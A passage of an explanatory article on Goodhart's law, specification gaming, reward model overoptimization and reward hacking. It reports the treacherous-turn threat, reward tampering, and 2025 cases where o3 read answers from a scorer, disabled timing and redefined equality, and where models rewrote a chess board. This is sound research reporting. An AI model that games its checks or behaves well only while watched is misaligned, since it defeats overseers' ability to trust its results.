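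Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because optimizing the proxy can make results on the goal worse. A proxy that tracks the goal in ordinary conditions may reach extreme values only in very different conditions, where the relationship may no longer hold. Height, for example, is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

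Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, which can be drawn as a scatter plot with the goal on the horizontal axis and the proxy on the vertical one. The points cluster around a line that slopes up to the right, so a point with a higher proxy value usually has a higher goal value too. No point can lie outside a large circle centered on the average. A moderate search for the highest proxy value finds a point above and to the right of the center. A search through an enormous number of points eventually finds one near the top of the circle, which is directly above the center, where the goal value is only average. As the search grows, the goal value therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that experimenters later measured in trained models.

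Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. Someone may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line for a relationship that curves outside the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Garrabrant's remedy for both is moderation, which means choosing an option that scores high on the proxy but not so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. One version of this is quantilization, in which the system picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

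Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practicing. Garrabrant's test for telling causal Goodhart apart from the other three mechanisms is whether the problem disappears when you select cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it. Selecting good basketball players does yield taller people on average, although practicing doesn't make anyone taller.

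In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. He thought that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where the mistake could arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper has a human example that comes close to one. A teacher who wants students to learn, but who changes their grades, raises the measure without teaching them anything. They call this "metric manipulation". The cleaning robot that writes a million into its own score circuit does the same thing.

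Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with a different goal. If that party knows which proxy you select by, they have a reason to make high proxy values coincide with what they want. For example, players hoping to join the NBA might lie about their height. The paper adds a story, which may not be true, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty the authorities paid for dead ones.

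Garrabrant used the adversarial type to describe one of the main fears on the forums, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only while it is too weak to take over. Its designers want it to behave well forever, but they can only select for good behavior during training. An AI with some other aim has a strong incentive to pass that selection. Keeping the proxy secret might work against ordinary people, but Garrabrant expected it to fail against a superintelligent AI. He also suggested using a very simple proxy, to leave adversaries little room to interfere, but warned that this was not a good plan and was "just all I have".

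He considered this the main mechanism behind the original law, which agrees with Goodhart's own explanation. The other three mechanisms can operate without an adversary, so the taxonomy covers much more than Goodhart had in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed" because nobody had stated the older terms formally.

A later forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, proposed changes to the scheme and suggested testing its categories on collections of real cases. Manheim pointed out in a reply that the paper had already described the adversarial type as less clear than the others.

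The research group Convergence Analysis produced a more thorough revision. Mateusz wrote it up in or after 2024, based on the ideas of a colleague named Justin, and traces every Goodhart problem to a mistake about cause and effect. Someone who intervenes to change a target and reads the result from a measurement can be wrong about which things affect which (structure), how one quantity depends on another (function), or the odds of random events (randomness). In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure and extremal Goodhart is an error of function.

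Regressional and adversarial Goodhart fit less well. Mateusz explains regressional Goodhart as an intervention that raises the measurement directly as well as through the target. That describes an applicant who learns test-taking tricks, but not one who scored well by luck, because luck is not an intervention. Mateusz describes adversarial Goodhart as a case where conditions at the time of the intervention differ from those the person learned about. This is accurate, but it also covers changes that aren't responses to the choice of measure, such as a change in the weather. One commenter asked for examples from real data, such as language models that improve on a benchmark published before their training but not on one published afterwards.

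### Krakovna's list of hacks

On 2 April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a spreadsheet of AI systems that had found unintended solutions. The spreadsheet merged lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna (2018) used "specification gaming" for a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem the designer had in mind. She called specification gaming "a somewhat vague category" and reserved the term for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

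Krakovna may have coined "specification gaming", since she introduces it without crediting anyone and later papers cite her and her colleagues for it. Leike and colleagues had already written about "reward gaming" in 2017. "Specification" made the term broad enough to cover evolutionary algorithms, which have a fitness function instead of a reward and account for many of the examples on her list.

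In a later comment under the post, Krakovna explained why the length of the list mattered. People who see one example tend to answer that the designer can just close the loophole. They find that harder to believe after fifty examples, when the next loophole could be anywhere. This is a good reply to skeptics who treat every case as one designer's mistake, because it shows that such mistakes are common and hard to foresee, though the loopholes could still all have different causes.

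By April 2020 the list had grown to about 60 examples, and DeepMind published an article about them, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The article defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It compares this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for, and to a student copying the right answers to the homework.

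In one example of specification gaming, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block is difficult, so the agent flipped it upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

The circling boat in CoastRunners shows how a reward meant to help an agent learn can change the best strategy. An agent rewarded only at the finish line may take a very long time to find it by trial and error, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The boat was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track, and it earned more reward by circling back to the same blocks than by racing.

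For example, suppose the course has 40 blocks worth one point each, so a boat that races to the finish earns 40 points. Another boat finds three blocks that keep reappearing and hits all three every ten seconds. It earns 18 points a minute, so after two and a half minutes it has 45 points, more than the racer can earn in total.

The article notes that shaping can change the best strategy unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward equals the change in some rating of the agent's position, such as how close the boat is to the finish. A boat going in a circle would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so circling would add nothing to its total reward.

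Krakovna and colleagues point out that the boat succeeded by the standard of researchers who use games to compare learning algorithms, because it got a high score. The fault lies in the specification, and such faults matter more as algorithms improve. They put the Lego trick at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Both were surprising ways to satisfy a goal, and Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart, so someone has to know what the designer wanted.

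### A cause and a behavior

Garrabrant's terms classify failures by cause, while "specification gaming" describes a behavior. An observer can apply the newer term by comparing what the agent did with what the designer asked for and what the designer wanted, without working out why the proxy failed. This makes cases easy to collect, and researchers have since applied the term to language models that cheat at chess.

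Even in a simple case, it can be hard to tell which kind of Goodhart is the cause. The boat looks like extremal Goodhart, because circling produces scores far outside the range of ordinary races. It also fits causal Goodhart, because the agent raised its score through a mechanism that had nothing to do with racing. Garrabrant's test doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on which recordings are included. If you picked the highest score among recordings of people trying to win, you would probably get a good racer, but if the recordings included every possible way to steer a boat, you would get one going in circles. Manheim and Garrabrant expected the mechanisms to occur together often.

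The remedy for a flawed measure depends on why it fails. A company that knows its hiring test is merely noisy should still hire the top scorer, but one that suspects extremal Goodhart should avoid the most extreme result. The term "specification gaming" doesn't identify the cause, so the DeepMind article discusses causes separately: badly designed reward shaping, incomplete descriptions of the goal, errors in rewards learned from people, and simulator bugs. One such bug let a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The article treats these bugs as serious because the designer of a real traffic system might likewise assume that its software has no security holes.

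The newer term is also narrower in two ways. It excludes ordinary regressional Goodhart, since nobody would call hiring the company's new employee a hack. It also fits poorly with the treacherous turn, the case that had most worried people on the forums, in which an AI behaves well throughout training because it is waiting for an opportunity. Such an AI satisfies the specification and, for the time being, the designer's intention, so there is no visible hack to add to a list until it stops behaving well.

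The term also grew to cover reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter had separated gaming a reward function from tampering with it, but the DeepMind article, which Everitt co-wrote, counts preventing reward tampering as one of three challenges in solving specification gaming. Its example of tampering is a traffic system that nudges users toward easier-to-reach destinations so that it can satisfy them more easily.

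### Mapping one scheme onto the other

The DeepMind article never mentions Goodhart's law, although Krakovna and Kumar, who co-wrote it, had connected the law to specification problems in detail eight months earlier. Their *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019) tries to fit Garrabrant's four mechanisms to a classification that divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The specification part distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wishes for), the design specification (the objective the designer states) and the revealed specification (the objective an observer would infer from the agent's behavior).

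Krakovna and Kumar needed finer distinctions, so they added two levels. The model specification is the best description of the designer's wishes that the chosen formal language allows. The implementation specification is the program that actually runs. This makes five levels, with four gaps between them.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formal language cannot express everything the designer wants | Regressional |
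| Model to design | The stated objective is a poor one, which leads to specification gaming or side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent tampers with the program or data that determine its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent behaves badly for other reasons, such as unsafe exploration | None |

They classify the boat's behavior as extremal Goodhart. Following the track scored higher than slightly different ways of racing, so the designers had reason to think the score rewarded good racing. But circling, a very different strategy outside the range the designers had considered, scored even higher.

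The match is closest for tampering. The true goal normally affects the proxy, but the agent instead changes something else that affects the proxy, such as the rule for scoring rocks and diamonds in Everitt and Hutter's example. This fits Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart exactly and supplies the AI example he had been missing. It also suggests a remedy, a design in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, which Everitt and Hutter had already reached without using Goodhart's name.

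The table has no row for adversarial Goodhart. An adversary can exploit any difference between the goal and the proxy, so Krakovna and Kumar suspected that it could appear anywhere between the ideal specification and the implementation. They also doubted their distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart, because a poor choice of formal language can produce errors that all point in the same direction, which are less like noise than like a model that fails at the extremes. In the table, specification gaming and tampering belong to different gaps, but by April 2020 the DeepMind article had broadened "specification gaming" to include tampering.

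One of the two authors, most likely Krakovna, later reviewed the post on the Alignment Forum. The review is in the first person, and Krakovna had also put the post on her own blog. She still endorsed the mapping and said that writing it had helped her, because the parts she could not match were usually the ones that had confused her most. She had hoped readers would propose other ways to connect the two schemes, but few did, and she concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was "less valuable than I thought".

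Low engagement is weak evidence about whether a mapping is correct, and a few people did use the mapping. An introduction to reward misspecification linked to the post in October 2023. But forum writers were still linking to the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, in July 2026, when one cited it in a post about language models that gave the maximum electric shocks in a simulated obedience experiment.

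## Goodhart's law and reward model overoptimization

To confirm that the goal value rises and then falls, as in Garrabrant's scatter plot, someone has to measure both the goal and the proxy as optimization pressure increases. A list of hacks isn't enough, because each entry records only where the optimization ended up. Researchers at OpenAI took these measurements with language models in 2022 and called the optimization that lowered the goal value "overoptimization".

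### Training a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already write passable answers. It produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

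1 / (1 + e^(score of *B* − score of *A*)).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

Developers can use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-*n* for experiments because it is easy to analyze mathematically. Choosing the best of 64 answers also gave better results than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions.

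The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, made by people with biases, between answers that the language model wrote before optimization. If the longer answers were usually better, the reward model may give high scores to any long answer, including the rambling ones that an optimized model learns to write.

To limit overoptimization, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving the answer and the starting model's. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

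### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure how the true quality of answers changes as the proxy score rises. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

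The gold model scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

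One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. They note that single questions don't follow as clean a trend as the average over many. The gold model's score for the pothole answer shows that its scores can differ from what a person would say.

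They found a simple formula for each method's averages. Both formulas use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so *d* behaves like a distance. The starting model's gold score is set to 0, and α and β are fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how much the gold score gains at first, and β describes how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The peaks in the table follow from the formulas, but the example coefficients are invented.

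| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β log *d*) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × the distance at the peak |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Example peak | 1.25, at *d* = 2.5 | About 1.8, at *d* ≈ 4.5 |

In the best-of-*n* example, the gold score is *d*(1 − 0.2*d*), which peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The score then declines slowly, to about 1.16 with 60,000 answers and zero with about 200 billion.

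Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start, and the researchers say it probably doesn't hold near there.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score could rise further before it fell. More training data also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever its size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its initial answers were better. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

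At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

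### What the curves show about Goodhart's mechanisms

Gao and colleagues interpret their formulas using the four mechanisms named by Manheim and Garrabrant, beginning with regressional Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed noise, as in the hiring test, can make the expected gold score lower than the proxy score, but can't make it fall as the proxy score rises. The measured gold scores did fall, so this kind of noise can't be the only cause.

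"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score, and therefore most of β, to extremal Goodhart, because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. It attributes the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. For example, suppose the proxy score rises by 1.25 for each unit of *d* in the best-of-*n* example. When the gold score peaks at 1.25, the proxy score is about 3.1. Of the gap of nearly 1.9 points, about 0.6 would be regressional and 1.25 extremal.

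This division is an interpretation, because the experiment doesn't test the causes separately. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length, and the language model can then write longer answers that are no more informative. The loss would look like the effect of noise in the curves. In a 2025 workshop paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi treat causality as a central question in formalizing the law.

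Even a fall in the gold score doesn't prove that extremal Goodhart is the cause. Independent noise with enough extreme values can also make the score rise and then fall, though never below its starting level, because favoring answers with a high total of quality and independent noise can't favor low quality on average. A gold score below the starting model's would therefore rule out any kind of independent noise as the whole explanation.

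The experiment does not cover adversarial Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that are. One such case is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well only while it is being tested. That model could produce an excellent curve, because the gold model would score its answers highly.

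The measurements still clarified Goodhart's law. The old saying predicts that a proxy will fail once it becomes a target, but not when or how badly. With a fitted curve, researchers can estimate the best point to stop optimizing and check whether a larger reward model moves that point. The curve can also turn out to be wrong, as it could have when Gao and colleagues extended their experiment to 60,000 answers.

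The meaning of "overoptimization" narrowed. Manheim and Garrabrant used the word in their 2018 abstract for optimization that had become "ineffective or harmful". Gao and colleagues later used it only for the harmful kind. They described it as a special case of specification gaming, which they treated as another name for reward hacking.

The experiment also leaves out a problem that RLHF has in practice, which is that people's labels can differ from what they really want. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation, since they measure only the difference between the proxy and the gold model. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the people giving the feedback approved. An experiment that treats the labels as the truth would count this as a success.

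### Why more optimization can reduce the true reward

Other researchers kept the name "Goodhart's law" and tried to explain the curve. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

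That figure depends on how they chose the rewards, and it includes drops of any size, so it is a poor estimate of how often a real reward function would fail. But it shows that the effect can occur without a language model or a learned reward model, and that it is far from universal.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains overoptimization geometrically. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along that side in whichever direction still increases the proxy reward.

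The shape is like a room seen from above, where the true reward increases to the north and the proxy increases to the northeast. Someone following the proxy from the middle of the room gains on both until they reach a wall that runs 10 degrees south of east. Each meter they then walk eastward along the wall raises the proxy by 0.57 but takes them 0.17 meters farther south. The true reward starts to fall because the wall blocks every direction that would improve both, even though the proxy and its angle to the true reward haven't changed.

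Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to design a rule for stopping training early. The designer has to know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the ratio of the proxy's gain per unit of distance to its steepest possible gain falls below the sine of that angle. In the room, the angle is 45 degrees and its sine is 0.71, so the walker stops at the wall, where that ratio is 0.57.

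The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop early enough for every possible true reward within the given angle. In the room example, the walker should have kept going if the true reward had increased to the east instead. The rule also offers no guarantee if the designer underestimates the angle, which may be hard to estimate without knowing the true reward.

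### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

Forum discussion turned to how much damage a proxy's errors can do. Thomas (2023) concluded in the LessWrong post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that this depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. The post's name for the worst case, "catastrophic Goodhart", became the title of a research paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), which applied the idea to RLHF with a KL penalty. Garrabrant's four names had moved from a post to a paper in much the same way.

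As in Garrabrant's formula, the proxy reward is the true utility plus an error, *X*. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Formally, for every *t* > 0,

e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞.

With such errors, a model can obtain an enormous proxy reward while barely changing its behavior. Suppose the error exceeds *t* in one out of every *t*³ answers from the starting model, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The KL penalty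 therefore does little to prevent the change. Nearly all the answers are no better or worse than before, so the optimization has achieved nothing useful.

This trick fails if extreme errors are rare enough. If the probability of an error above *t* were e^(−*t*), both versions would require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the difference between goal and measure.

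*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses "catastrophic" in an unusual sense. A reader objected that its theorems describe an outcome only as bad as not optimizing at all, while the word suggests something much worse. The theorems don't address catastrophes in the ordinary sense, such as an AI using up the world's resources for its own aims.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the pieces of text a language model works with) and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so their tests don't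 rule out more extreme rewards.

If reward models have light tails, the theory seems to conflict with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the assumption of independence is probably wrong. Answers with a large error may have features that make them worse, as when a proxy overrates long answers and the extra length annoys the reader. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. If the first explanation is correct, researchers have to examine the overrated answers as well as the tails.

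### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model, despite the usual name. But their best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

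Gao and colleagues had not found a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. For *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With little optimization, the developer underuses the data. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly log *M*, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to identify better answers, and further optimization mostly exploits the proxy's mistakes.

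They tested the data part of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on *M* comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score from best-of-*n* sampling, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. √*M* explained only 80.3%. If the gain is proportional to √log *M*, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%. The law describes the best result a developer can hope for and has no term for the decline after the peak.

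Gao and colleagues had suggested, on what they called weak evidence, that proxies with equal losses on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. Its reward models are language models that compare two stories and name the better one. The "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the "Answer-Only" models give just the verdict. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes in a held-out set.

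Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size tested. But when the judges were used to train language models to write stories, Answer-Only judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The ratings are Elo scores, computed from pairwise comparisons. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters each, the writer trained with the Thinking judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while the writer trained with the Answer-Only judge peaked at 961.

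Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories evidently doesn't show how a judge will handle stories that a model learns to write for it. Larger judges tended to give better results, as in the 2022 experiment. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not have caused the difference between them. The ranking may also depend on the gold model. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, the result was inconclusive.

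## Reward hacking as a name for language models that cheat on tasks

Overoptimization sets in only after a certain amount of training, so a designer might hope for a proxy that stays safe however much a system optimizes it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists and gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. Three years later, many researchers were using the term for cheating on a task by a language model that has already been trained, which falls outside that definition.

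### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Write *J*₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) for what it earns under the other. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy that raises it lowers the true reward. It may still miss an improvement in the true reward.

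Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans, and the proxy reward uses a separate set of room values.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
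| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3) |

Ignoring the kitchen does no harm in the top row, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy counts. But this holds only if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A robot that tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails earns an average of 0.5 from the proxy and 0.5 in true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a lower proxy score, 0, even though it earns a higher true reward, 1.

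Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any policy that can choose its actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless for training, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

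The room that illustrated Karwowski and colleagues' work helps explain the result. The true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the northeast, so a step slightly south of east raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. As long as there is space to move in every direction, any two reward functions that point in different directions allow some such step. Skalse and colleagues show that this remains true when considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still leave space to move. But with a finite list of policies, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that don't rank all the policies identically.

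They infer that a reward function for a narrow task will be hackable when the true reward covers everything people care about. The inference is valid, but they admit that their definition is very strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy solves climate change instead of washing dishes, even though a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that designers can't rule out hacking in advance by choosing a good proxy, but it doesn't estimate how often hacking will occur.

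*Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a looser definition, which starts from a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 version. The two definitions give very different results in the earlier best-of-*n* example, where the gold score started to fall after about 1,400 answers but returned to its starting level only at about 200 billion. That proxy is hackable under the 2022 definition because the score falls at all, while nothing before 200 billion answers would count as reward hacking under the 2024 definition.

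The 2022 paper's own wording was inconsistent. The conference website lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the abstract there defines "reward hacking", and labels in one figure of the published version still call the proxies "gameable". Everitt and Hutter had used "reward gaming" specifically to exclude tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering too.

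### What METR counted as reward hacking

Both formal definitions concern a policy optimized for the proxy. METR, which tests how well AI models can work on their own, dropped that condition in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The report describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, on programming and AI research tasks.

One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer worked out the correct answer, then ran o3's program, compared the outputs and measured the time. In one run, o3's program searched the scorer's running code for the correct answer and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another run, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that any output would count as correct.

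METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of its 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set. o3 cheated in all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task, making a script run faster, so the 30% rate on RE-Bench doesn't show how often o3 cheats in general. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught, so its counts may be too low.

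Asking o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR ran the script task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. The count was 16 with the original prompt, 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 19 when METR asked for methods the task's designer had likely intended. Twenty runs are too few to show that asking for the intended methods made cheating more likely, but it clearly didn't help. When METR showed o3 its plan for the graphics program and asked whether this followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners boat, which had no concept of a race's purpose.

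In a footnote, METR says it follows the common convention of calling any cheating on a task "reward hacking", even though the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward during training and was now cheating in similar situations. That is plausible, but METR couldn't check it without the training runs.

METR had no reward to refer to, so it had to decide case by case what counted as a hack. In one programming contest task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly believed were available. METR counted this as a hack even though o3 could gain nothing from it, because training might have instilled the habit. METR left out another task because it couldn't tell whether o3 was breaking a rule deliberately or had forgotten it.

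*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, an informal replication with adapted scenarios, also found that o3 cheated by far the most of five models, often after being told not to. The title uses "like" to avoid any claim about training. Other writers are less careful, and *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses "reward-hack / cheat" as a single verb for what models often do on very difficult, long-running jobs. Redwood adds that the models don't make the cheating clear in their output, whereas METR had found o3 quite open about it.

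### Chess, misalignment and eight ways to cheat

In another well-known 2025 experiment, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked language models to beat a powerful chess program, and some of them replaced the opponent or rewrote the board. The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (Kei, 2025) recounts the experiment and lists it as reward hacking. Bondarenko and colleagues called it specification gaming and, according to a commenter who had read their paper closely, explicitly did not claim to have shown reward hacking.

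Anthropic's 2025 paper on misalignment arising from reward hacking involved training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, cite it as evidence that rewarding a model for certain hacks can lead to more harmful behavior elsewhere. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), a forum post, interprets Anthropic's definition as cheating on tasks, plus the claim that a faulty training reward taught the model to cheat. Either meaning of "reward hacking" therefore fits Anthropic's paper.

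Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge both meanings in a footnote. They chose "specification gaming" for what they measured, which is any action that scores highly on an evaluation but that the model's developers or users did not intend. Their eight settings include these four, of which only data entry is a coding task:

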